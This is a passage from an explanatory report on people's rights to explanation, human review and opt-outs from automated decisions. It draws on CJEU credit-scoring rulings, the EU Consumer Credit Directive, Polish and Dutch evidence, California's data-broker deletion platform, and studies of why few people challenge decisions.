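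The ruling applies only when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several can argue that the score did not determine the outcome, and the applicant will rarely have the evidence to dispute this. The ruling also did not get OQ a loan, and it came more than five years after she complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. SCHUFA argued that the case no longer served a purpose because it had already erased her score. The Australian government had similarly wiped out a Robodebt claimant's debt before her hearing, but this time the court went ahead with the case.

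### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation?

People whom a bureau had scored could now ask it for an explanation, and a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled how much it had to tell them. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case, in which an Austrian phone company turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged that she wasn't creditworthy.

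According to the full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer showed that she had very good credit. The referring court saw clear signs that this didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. The explanation was therefore useless for contesting the refusal, since it described a score that nobody would have refused.

A court-appointed expert wanted the company to hand over the data and mathematical formula it had used to score the woman, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check whether the company was telling the truth.

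The Court of Justice, however, held that neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people can't understand them. The company must explain its procedure and principles in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. For a loan, the company could say, "With two missed payments instead of four, you would have passed." If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

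This improves on SCHUFA's broad outline because an applicant can compare "four missed payments" with her own bank statements and dispute the number if it's wrong. But the explanation is still more useful for challenging bad data than for challenging a bad model. She can learn from it that two fewer missed payments would have been enough, but not whether people with four missed payments usually repay their loans. To find that out, somebody would need the repayment results for many borrowers, which is closer to what the expert had asked for.

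Regulators can also demand better explanations without waiting for a customer to sue. Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna in March 2022 for giving unclear information about its automated credit decisions. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but the authority also expected it to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

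### The new right to human review

A right to challenge lenders' decisions specifically has just come into effect in parts of the EU. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever a lender's assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This is much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal or by saying that the score was only one factor.

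The applicant can request a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her without delay and, if the assessment was automated, must also tell her about her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Unlike the American notice, this one should therefore direct her to a person at the lender.

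Under the same article, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, so the reviewer can't approve someone just because they make a sympathetic case. The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't say what information the reviewer must look at. A lender could presumably run the same data through the same model and have someone confirm the result, although a court might not accept that as human intervention.

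EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to adopt laws implementing the consumer credit directive and were supposed to apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Austria's new consumer credit act implements the directive, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement from the Handelsverband, the country's retail association. Spain missed the adoption deadline, even though in October Brussels had given it two months to act, Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) also lists Portugal among the countries that still have work to do, while Italy has passed a decree with an adaptation period.

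These delays matter because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country turns it into national law. A Spaniard whose bank refuses her credit this month can still rely on Article 22, which has a narrower test, but she normally can't enforce the directive against the bank.

Where it applies, the directive covers loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" purchases that earlier credit rules left out, but it excludes mortgages. The number of people entitled to a review should therefore rise sharply. The new rules have been in force for about two weeks, so it is too early for a meaningful count of how many people will ask for one.

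### What happened in Poland

Poland introduced a similar right to an explanation in May 2019, so its experience gives some idea of what to expect. Anyone who applies to a bank for credit can ask for a written account of the factors behind the bank's assessment. The right covers both approvals and refusals, whether staff or software made the decision. EDRi expected it to help people catch mistakes such as a missing zero in their income.

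For AlgorithmWatch's *In Poland, a law made loan algorithms transparent. Implementation is nonexistent*, a journalist asked the country's ten largest banks how many requests they had received. Five didn't answer. Millennium Bank, mBank and BNP Paribas answered but gave no figures. PKO Bank Polski, the country's largest bank, reported 859 requests without saying over what period. Credit Agricole reported 1,025 since May 2019, including 443 in 2020.

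Credit Agricole must have received most of its other 582 requests in the last eight months of 2019, which suggests that monthly requests roughly halved in the right's first full year. Publicity for the new law may have faded, or fewer people may have applied for credit during the pandemic.

AlgorithmWatch compares these counts with almost 6.8 million instalment loans that Polish banks granted to consumers between April 2019 and November 2020. That comparison doesn't give an uptake rate, which would require the number of people who applied to each bank. The loans come from all banks but the requests come from only two, and the loan figure leaves out people whom a bank refused, who had the most reason to ask. Still, uptake was almost certainly very low. If PKO had received only 100,000 applications, its 859 requests would be less than 1% of them, and as the country's largest bank it presumably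 received many more.

People who asked for an explanation often got little information. One journalist bought a games console on credit and asked Santander Consumer Bank to explain why it had approved him. The bank took three months to send a page and a half listing eight general factors, such as household data and source of income. He couldn't tell whether a lower salary or having a family would have changed the decision.

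Poland's financial regulator examined a group of lenders and, in its *Komunikat Urzędu Komisji Nadzoru Finansowego* (2020), criticised the same practice of naming categories of data without the details that had affected the person's case. The regulator wanted individual explanations that told refused applicants how to improve their chances. It also recommended that every refusal state how long the applicant had to ask for an explanation, because some lenders had set no time limit for people who never became customers.

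### What lenders would have to publish

A figure like PKO's 859 would become informative if the bank also published how many applications it received and refused over the same period. The bank should count people as well as requests, and separate refusals made by software alone from those in which an employee meaningfully influenced the decision. It should also give separate totals for requests for an explanation, a data correction and a human review, since someone who asks why she was refused hasn't necessarily contested the decision.

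For each review, the lender would have to record the outcome and the reason for any change. A reviewer might approve a loan because the applicant sent a new payslip, because the credit bureau had mixed up two people, or because the model had misjudged accurate data. Only the last suggests a fault in the model, but a single overturn rate combines all three. The records should also include people who correct their file and apply again. A lender could find many of them by checking which refused applicants returned within, say, six months and got a loan.

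American mortgage lenders already have to report applications and refusals under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, generally with the reasons for refusal and the automated underwriting system they used, but they don't have to report whether the applicant asked for reconsideration. Article 18 of the EU directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they relied on, but it doesn't require them to publish the number of reviews. A national regulator could ask for that number along with the number of refusals, and lenders setting up a review process this winter could record both from the start.

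## How often do people use data protection rights and opt-outs?

Data protection law gives people rights against airlines, insurers, social networks and online shops as well as lenders. Published figures on how often people use those rights tend to combine three things: requests for information about an automated decision, requests for human review of one, and opt-outs from profiling or the sale of personal data. Published totals for opt-outs are large, evidence on information requests is scattered, and there is almost no evidence on human review, even though it is the most direct way to change a decision.

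### Requests for information

People can use an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask about an automated decision. But many access requests are for something else, such as medical notes or a former employer's emails, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how many people question automated decisions.

In *DPC national report findings under the Coordinated Enforcement Framework for 2024* (2025), Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls access one of the most frequently exercised rights, but this only compares it with other rights. The commission took part in a Europe-wide action that covered 1,185 organisations, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Adopts Report on GDPR Right of Access* (2025). In Ireland, at least, the aim was to find out how well organisations understood the guidelines on access, not how many people use the right. *CEF 2024*, by the data protection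 officers' federation EFDPO, reports that organisations were more likely to comply well if they were large or received many requests.

To calculate an uptake rate, a regulator would also need to know how many people each organisation holds data on. California's rules come closer to providing this. A company that handles the personal data of at least 10 million residents in a year must publish how many requests it receives to see, correct or delete data. If such a company reported 50,000 deletion requests, at most 0.5% of those residents could have made one. The true share would be lower still if the company counted requests from everyone, not just Californians, as the rules allow.

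Surveys have a clearer denominator. In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) asked 835 people in Britain whether they had ever used the right of access. Ten percent had, 13% didn't know they had the right, and 77% had never felt the need to use it. The sample came from a recruitment company and was younger and better educated than the general population, so it doesn't give a precise national rate.

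That 10% covers any request to any organisation over about three years, so the rate for a single organisation must be far lower. If each respondent had dealt with 50 organisations, and each person who used the right had used it once, the group would have made 84 requests out of a possible 41,750, or 0.2%. Only some of those requests would have been about automated decisions.

People who get no proper answer can complain to a regulator. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, and 21 replied. About half of those kept separate statistics on access complaints. Only two mentioned complaints about access to information on automated decisions, and each had received one.

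The Maltese complaint predated the GDPR. In the Spanish case, CaixaBank's payments company had refused a man a credit card, and he complained in 2020 that it had not fully answered his access request. The regulator agreed and ordered a full answer. The company had not told him whether software made the decision or explained the decision's logic.

Probably more than two people in Europe were dissatisfied. Most access complaints were about late, missing or incomplete replies, and some of those may have involved automated decisions without the regulator recording it. A person also has to suspect that software was involved, ask about it and get a poor answer before having grounds to complain.

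### What people get when they ask

Wulf and Seizov also tested the right themselves by asking 100 companies and public bodies how they used AI, algorithms and automated decisions. They or their colleagues already had accounts or contracts with these organisations, which included small firms and 11 of Germany's 100 largest companies. The sample isn't representative, so the results can't be extended to the whole economy.

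All 100 eventually answered, in 23 days on average. Sixty-four replied fully to the first message and 21 needed a reminder or a clarification. The other 15 took four to eight messages, and an ordinary customer might well have given up before then.

| What the organisation said about its automated processing | Organisations |
|---|---|
| It did none | 31 |
| No clear answer | 6 |
| It did some, but the explanation was incomplete | 45 |
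| It did some, and explained it fully | 18 |

Excluding the 31 replies that reported no automated processing, 18 of the remaining 69 (26%) gave a full explanation. This was a demanding standard, which included describing the mathematical nature of the processing and its consequences for the customer. More replies, 57 of the 100, met the GDPR's general standard of clear and sufficient information, but someone who wants to contest a decision probably needs something closer to the stricter standard. Of the 22 organisations that disclosed automated credit checks, only the online optician Mister Spex described both its method and the data it used.

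The denials are hard to check. The sample included eight airlines with very similar businesses. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing and easyJet mentioned only cookies, while Lufthansa described credit checks and a system for detecting stolen cards. Wulf and Seizov suspect that the airlines' practices differ much less than their answers do.

Researchers in Germany ran a similar test in spring 2021 with 12 ordinary customers, none of whom had used the right before. All 12 used the same template letter to ask their household insurers about automated decisions. The insurers included nine of the ten largest in the country.

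Ten of the 12 requests received a reply within four weeks. One reply took more than four months. One insurer never answered, and when the customer called, they learned that nobody read the data protection mailbox.

The replies that came promptly were often unhelpful. One insurer sent a consent form for advertising. Another sent all the personal data it held but didn't mention automated decisions. Two cited trade secrets, and one referred its customer to the industry's code of conduct but gave the wrong article. Two customers of the same insurer sent it identical letters and got different answers.

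Some replies were better. One insurer said clearly that it had made no automated decision about the customer. Another listed the factors behind the premium and how much some of them counted, so the customer could see what might lower the price. Twelve requests are too few to estimate how often insurers reply well. However, a regulator that checked only whether insurers met the deadline would have passed most of these.

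Custers and Heijne asked regulators what companies generally provide, rather than sending requests themselves. Three of the ten that answered said companies describe how their algorithms work. When asked what a company *should* provide, 69% of those who answered considered such a description essential. Ten regulators also reported that companies had cited trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained about access. These are regulators' impressions, and regulators mostly hear about requests that went badly.

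### Requests for human review

Counts of requests for human review are much harder to find. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish them. And if a customer rings her bank and asks someone to look at her application again, the bank may not record this as a use of Article 22.

It is also unclear how many people are entitled to ask for human review, partly because that depends on whether organisations admit to making automated decisions. In Wulf and Seizov's sample, 66 organisations reported some form of automated processing, but only about 17 mentioned automated decision-making. The rest could answer a request for human review by saying that they had made no automated decision. Some might have to answer differently today, because the SCHUFA judgment has since established that a credit score can itself be a decision, and a third of the 66 reported automated credit scoring.

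In the survey of 835 people, 56% didn't know whether an algorithm had made a decision about them, 22% said one had, and 22% said none had.

The survey also asked when a human should review an algorithm's decision.

| When a human should review the decision | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Only if the consumer complains | 21% |
| Whenever the decision affects the consumer negatively | 30% |
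| Always | 45% |

Three-quarters therefore wanted human review without having to ask for it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR offers roughly what the 21% chose. The question didn't mention cost or delay, and some respondents would presumably change their minds if every online purchase had to wait for human review. Still, a rule that sent every refusal to a human would be closer to what most respondents wanted than Article 22(3) is.

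### Switching off personalised recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. In principle, a platform can count exactly how many people choose this version, so social media feeds should be a good place to compare what people say they want with what they do.

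*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2022. When asked which kind of feed they would prefer, 38% chose recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, 18% chose recommendations based on the choices of similar users, and 19% chose content presented at random. The other 25% didn't know.

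This is where the often-quoted figure of 20% comes from. It rises to 26% if we leave out the people who didn't know. It might be higher still if the alternative were the newest posts from accounts that a user follows, which platforms can offer, because few people are likely to want random posts. Germans were more likely than average to reject personalisation, and Germany was the only EU country in the survey.

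A differently worded question produced far more support. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland before the 2024 European elections. Sixty-one percent wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and show them content they had chosen, and 9% were opposed. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and the wording makes the alternative sound appealing. The poll also asked about the default for everyone, and someone may want a different default without planning to change their own settings.

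Judging by published figures, nobody outside the platforms knows how many people switch to recommendations without profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users make this switch. The Digital Services Act requires the platforms to publish risk assessments and audits, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that these contain few specific metrics.

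The nearest available figure is for an optional feature that Meta offered to remind teenagers to take a break. Meta correctly projected internally that 99% of them would not use it, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026). A break reminder differs from a feed, and teenagers aren't typical users, but actual use of feeds without profiling could easily be closer to 1% than to 20%.

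#### How the default changes the result

Suppose 20 out of 100 users would rather have a feed without profiling and 80 prefer a personalised one. Suppose only one in ten people who dislike a setting changes it. If the platform profiles everyone by default, 2 of the 20 switch and 98 people have a personalised feed. If the default is no profiling, 8 of the 80 switch and 92 people have a feed without it. Preferences are the same in both cases, but the share of people whose feed doesn't use profiling rises from 2% to 92%.

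The default has an even stronger effect if opting out is only temporary. Facebook and Instagram used to return users to a profiled feed whenever they reopened the app, so people had to opt out every time. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for Dutch users. Meta did so in January 2026, though Fabbri reports that about 4% of users didn't see the change until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

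Under the old design, each choice of the other feed lasted for one session at most, so counting everyone who had ever chosen it would have greatly overstated how much people used it. The share of viewing time spent in each feed would be a better measure. Meta could also compare the Netherlands with Belgium, where the court's order doesn't apply, to see how much a lasting choice raises use. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

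### Opt-outs with published totals

California has published much better numbers for an opt-out from data sales. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. For years, state law had let Californians ask brokers to delete their data, but they had to approach each broker separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that, according to the brokers' latest disclosures, about 150 of some 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests. Most had received few or no requests to stop selling or sharing data.

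On 1 January 2026, California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a single request to every registered data broker. It received 18,000 requests in its first 48 hours and more than 242,000 by 27 February, according to White, in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026), in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, gave a total of just over 345,000 on 7 August. The average therefore fell from about 4,200 requests a day up to 27 February to about 640 a day after that.

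Less than three weeks later, on 25 August, the state announced that more than 500,000 people had registered, as MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, and the publicity may have brought in many new users. But some of the increase may not be real, because the earlier figure counted requests and the later one counted registrations.

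Half a million people are only about 1.3% of California's 39 million residents, but the platform was less than eight months old and had produced far more requests than the old system. According to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), there are more than 580 brokers, so half a million people can generate about 290 million requests. A broker that received no requests last year may now have 500,000 to process, even though none of those people singled it out. The number of people is therefore a better basis for comparing the two systems than the number of requests, because requests per person have risen several hundredfold.

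A request also doesn't always lead to a deletion. Brokers have to match it to their own records, and the result depends on what details the person supplies and what the broker holds, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). About a third of requests include at least one identifier other than a name or address, such as a phone's advertising ID or a vehicle identification number, which can improve the match. Brokers can also refuse to delete data that the law exempts. They have to report how many requests they refuse and on what legal grounds, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*, so it should eventually be possible to calculate a success rate as well as an uptake rate.

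England's health service can use patients' confidential records for research and planning unless they opt out. Roughly one in twenty patients has done so since the national opt-out began in 2018. More than a million opted out in June 2021 alone, when the press was covering a plan to collect records from family doctors. Before that month, the opt-out rate was much lower, even though the law and the default were the same.

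In both England and California, people's data can be used unless they opt out, so about 95% of English patients and nearly 99% of Californians remain included. If people had to opt in instead, the invented example of the 100 users suggests that most would probably remain outside. Neither percentage shows how many people approve of how others use their data.

### Why opting out of data sales is different from refusing a decision

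A Californian who uses DROP is objecting to the trade in her data by companies she may never have heard of, but she isn't refusing an automated decision. Her bank can still use software to assess her loan application, and a credit bureau can still send the bank her credit report, because the deletion law doesn't cover data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates.

The form also takes her less than ten minutes, and she is unlikely to miss anything the brokers did for her. Her request stays in effect, so a broker that acquires her data again has to delete it again. But someone who refuses an automated loan decision may wait longer for an answer, can't be sure that a human will be more generous, and has to refuse again with the next lender. We might therefore expect fewer people to refuse automated decisions than to opt out of data sales.

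But people who have just lost something have a stronger reason to act. Most DROP users can't point to a particular harm from a broker, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a scan knows what they were denied. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024, about nine times the share of Californians who had registered with DROP. The first rate is a share of refusals and the second is a share of all residents, whether or not a broker has harmed them, so the DROP figure could be too high or too low as a guide to how many people would refuse an automated decision.

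Better evidence may come from California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A lender that offers an opt-out instead of an appeal could record how many people refuse an automated decision on a real loan application. It would also need to record how long a human decision takes, since some applicants may accept the automated one only because they need the money quickly.

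## Why do so few people use these rights, and does it mean they are content?

An organisation hears only from people who complete every step of challenging a decision, and people can drop out at any step without being content. Some who stay silent probably are satisfied, or at least accept that the organisation was right. But an organisation that refuses 100,000 people a year and hears from a few hundred may conclude that all the rest are satisfied. HMRC came close to this with its child benefit suspensions.

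### The steps before a challenge

Even if the model was wrong about the woman whose bank refused her a loan, she has to notice the decision before she can challenge it. That is easy when a refusal arrives within a minute, but some employers never reply to applicants, and landlords don't write to everyone they leave off a list. To use a right like Article 22, which covers only automated decisions, she also has to know that software was responsible. People who appeal to an insurer or a benefits tribunal don't need to know this. She then has to think the decision was wrong, know that she can challenge it, and find the right form, address and deadline. She also needs time, perhaps money, and enough hope of winning to make the effort worthwhile.

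Here is what might happen to 1,000 people whom software has wrongly refused.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the decision | 95% | 950 |
| Know that software made it | 50% | 475 |
| Think it was wrong | 60% | 285 |
| Know of the right | 60% | 171 |
| Find the route | 70% | 120 |
| Can bear the cost | 50% | 60 |
| Expect enough chance of success | 60% | 36 |

At each step, at least half of the remaining people continue, yet only 3.6% of the original group challenge the decision. I made up the percentages, but the result doesn't depend on any one of them being very low. If 80% of people got past each of the seven steps, 21% would challenge the decision, close to the 20% assumed earlier for the invented agency. Even if 90% got past each step, fewer than half would challenge it.

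Better information would solve only part of the problem. If the bank told every refused applicant that software had made the decision and that a person could review it, the second and fourth shares would rise to 100%. The number of people challenging would rise from 36 to 120, and the other 880 wrong refusals would still stand.

Each percentage in the table is a share of the people who got past the previous step. Surveys usually report shares of everyone surveyed, and multiplying those can overstate how many people drop out. For example, if 60% of people know of a right and 70% could find the form, multiplying gives 42%, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. If everyone who knows of the right could also find the form, 60% could do both.

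Other people can also take some of the steps for the person affected. A doctor's office knows how to appeal an insurer's refusal and can do it for the patient, which may be one reason appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage than they were under Robodebt.

### What Dutch residents know and do

The Dutch data protection authority has measured several of these steps in the same group of people. The research firm Invior ran the survey in April 2025, and the authority published it a year later, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). Invior invited 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. It also held three online focus groups with 21 people.

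Respondents were best at recognising algorithms where little was at stake. Most (87%) thought an algorithm was probably responsible when someone shopped for party supplies and then saw party advertising everywhere. Only 39% thought so when several large companies rejected the same job applicant, and 36% when someone who had waited a long time for social housing was never invited to a viewing.

Doubt about the job example was reasonable, because a 2020 report found that only a little over one in ten Dutch employers used algorithms to select or assess applicants. But the authority took the housing example from a real case. A man named Jason didn't know there was a decision to contest until he requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him from viewings.

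Companies may not be able to tell people either. The authority also surveyed 1,600 businesses, and most weren't entirely sure whether they used algorithms to process personal data, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond gaat bedrijfsleven helpen bij gebruik algoritmes*. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* (2026) reports that the authority, in draft guidance from April 2026, took the view that nobody can yet explain opaque models adequately. Even a company that knows it uses a model may therefore be unable to explain the result, and its customers would then struggle to tell whether the decision was wrong.

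#### A real right and an invented one

In the survey of residents, 37% didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Other data protection rights were much better known, with 89% aware that they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% aware that they could have it corrected or deleted. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to be wrong about their rights, but 40% of the most digitally skilled respondents also wrongly believed they had no right to human oversight.

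That leaves 63% who said they knew about the right, but some of them were probably guessing. Invior had included an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. If 37% of the people who had never heard of the real right also said they knew about it, only about 41% actually did. Out of 100 people, 41 know and say yes, and so do 37% of the other 59, or about 22, which gives the observed 63. This correction may be too large, because the invented right sounds a lot like Article 22, and someone who half remembered the real right could easily have mistaken the invented one for it.

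#### What people did about a bad decision

Nineteen percent of survey respondents, or about 280 people, said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them and couldn't explain why. They mentioned rejected job applications, blocked accounts, fines, refused loans and mistakes with benefits. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the data protection authority, and 39% didn't complain at all.

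Those who didn't complain gave these reasons:

- 31% didn't know they could.
- 27% didn't know where or how.
- 20% didn't think the matter was serious enough.
- 18% saw no point.

These percentages add up to 96%, so most people seem to have given a single reason. If so, nearly six in ten of those who stayed silent did so because they lacked basic information. Of everyone who reported an unexplained adverse decision, 39% stayed silent, and only 20% of that group, or about 8% of the total, did so because it didn't matter enough to them. In the focus groups, people said they wouldn't know where to start and doubted that anyone would believe them.

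A complaint rate of 44% is far higher than the appeal rates for health coverage or welfare debts. But the survey covers only people who had noticed a decision, disliked it and remembered it, and complaining can take much less work than appealing. These figures are compatible if most people either never reach that point or complain informally without making a formal challenge.

These results are uncertain, partly because only 15% of the people Invior invited completed the questionnaire. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender but not, for example, by education. People interested in algorithms were probably more likely to respond, so the general public may know even less about its rights. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond, which would make the 19% too high. The reasons for not complaining come from only about 110 people, so the 31% has a margin of error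 of roughly nine percentage points even if the sample was otherwise perfect.

The biggest limitation is that nobody confirmed any of these decisions was automated. PPC Land calls them automated, but the question was about decisions that an organisation couldn't explain, and officials and bank clerks make those too. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to unexplained decisions than to automated ones.

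### The cost of asking

People who know their rights still have to make an effort to use them. *Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, travel and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control. All three apply to challenging a decision as well as to making a claim, and someone accused of fraud by an automated system probably feels the psychological costs most.

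These obstacles affect some people more than others. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, with the largest drops among people with little education, low earnings or moderately severe conditions. The study looked at first applications, not appeals, but an appeal involves similar paperwork and comes after the person has already been refused.

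More direct evidence comes from health insurance. In a 2023 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, fewer than half of the insured adults who thought they had received a wrong medical bill challenged it. Those who didn't most often said they didn't know they had the right to, especially if they were younger or on low incomes. Almost two in five of those who challenged a bill got it reduced or cancelled.

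This is a problem for Shavell's model of appeals, in which a cost set at the right level discourages people with weak cases but not those with stronger ones. In the disability study, costs seem to have sorted people by education and income at least as much as by need.

#### Thirty-eight opt-out processes

How hard these rights are to use depends partly on how organisations design their forms. For *Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026), a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), two reviewers separately went through the opt-out processes of 38 companies, including data brokers, social networks and dating apps. They were trying to stop the sale and sharing of personal data, not to refuse an automated decision.

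| Obstacle | Companies out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading language | More than 20 |
| No clear link to the opt-out in the privacy policy | At least 17 |
| No clear link on the homepage | At least 15 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | At least 15 |
| No clear statement of what the opt-out won't do | At least 14 |
| Login or payment required | At least 11 |
| A privacy form with no option to stop sale and sharing | 6 |
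| Choices preselected against opting out | 4 |

Epsilon, a data broker, made people send separate requests to stop the sale and the sharing of their data. Whitepages, a people-search site, asked people for the web address of each profile they wanted removed, but put some of those profiles behind a paywall. HireVue, which sells job interview software, gave Californians an email address for opting out but gave no instructions to people in other states.

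EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, chose companies whose data practices seemed especially risky, so these rates don't represent companies in general. The list also counts Google and Meta twice, once for their main services and once for their AI models. The reviewers stopped just before submitting each form, so the study doesn't show how many people give up or whether the requests work. Kraczon and Sherman cite an earlier experiment in which mildly manipulative design more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Such design could presumably also keep many people from opting out.

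The effort also grows with the number of companies. An opt-out that takes ten minutes is tolerable once, but repeating it for 50 companies takes more than eight hours. California lets people send a single deletion request to all data brokers, which removes most of that work.

#### Social media users who didn't appeal

Social media platforms also make many automated decisions that people can appeal, although a deleted post usually matters less than a refused loan. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced content moderation. According to Lyons and colleagues, 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, and others expected no response.

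People who didn't appeal because they expected to fail may have been right. Among those who did appeal, some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, and others never got an answer or couldn't reach a human. A platform's statistics don't distinguish people who expect an appeal to fail from people who are content with the decision. A platform that ignores appeals will also receive fewer of them as people hear that it doesn't respond.

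The 44% appeal rate shouldn't be generalized to all users, because West's respondents wanted to describe their experiences of moderation, and people who had forgotten about a deleted post were unlikely to answer. The figure is interesting mainly because even in this motivated group, about half didn't appeal.

### Do people simply not mind?

Some people who don't use these rights must be content. When a well-run agency refuses people, most of them have nothing to gain from a challenge. In the British survey described earlier, 77% had never felt the need to request their data. The six-country survey of recommendation feeds also found that many people don't object to software as such.

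One way to test whether people who don't challenge decisions are content is to survey everyone affected soon after the decision. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after the site had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Some of the other 82% may have been unsure, and people tend to judge their own posts kindly, so the survey doesn't show how many removals were wrong. But if everyone who disagreed with a removal appealed, Reddit would get appeals over most removals, a rate few organisations of any kind see.

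#### What job seekers say they want

We can also find out whether people care about having these rights at all. Hiring is a good place to look, because both employers' and applicants' use of AI is growing strongly, according to *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one changed the chance that people would pick a system.

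| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrong rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest | 25.7 points |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation from the start on request (opt-out) | 12.9 points |
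| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Each pair contained two systems, so the average chance of a system being picked was 50%. An effect of 15.6 points therefore means people picked systems that offered an appeal about 58% of the time and systems without one about 42%.

So job seekers do value being able to appeal or opt out, which makes it hard to attribute low uptake to indifference. But having a human decide in the first place mattered about twice as much to them as being able to ask for one. Similarly, three-quarters of respondents in the British survey wanted human review without having to request it. Perhaps many people who don't use a right to human review want the review but don't want to have to ask for it.

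The experiment can't show how many people would appeal. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeal cost nothing, took no time and had no stated chance of failure. People can also value a right of appeal without expecting to use it. A job applicant can sincerely prefer a company that offers one and still not challenge a rejection because there are other jobs to apply for.

There is also some evidence that people put up with systems they object to, though this kind of resignation doesn't seem to be widespread. On average, participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring at 3.24 out of 5, and the legitimacy of such hiring at 2.85. For most people the two ratings roughly matched, and only 7.8% clearly doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but clearly intended to apply anyway.

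### When applicants could choose their interviewer

Real choices are better evidence than hypothetical ones. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, run with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. About 13,400 applications were in the choice group, and 78% of the applicants offered the choice picked the AI, which seems at first to support the view that people don't mind.

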